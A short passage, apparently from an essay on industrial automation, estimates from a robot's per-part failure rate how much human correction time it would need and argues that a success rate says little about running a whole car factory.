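If that figure applies to each part and the robot handles 1,000 parts in a shift, it will fail on about 40. A worker who takes two minutes to correct each failure would spend 80 minutes of the shift on corrections, so the robot could already save labour. Without the worker, only 66% of ten-part boxes would be free of errors, assuming that failures are independent.

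We also can't tell much from the success rate about how long the robot can run before it needs repair, or what happens when a supplier changes the shape of a part. People still have to order the parts, maintain the robot and decide which cars to build when a delivery is late. An AI in charge of the sceptics' car factory would have to do all of that for a year.
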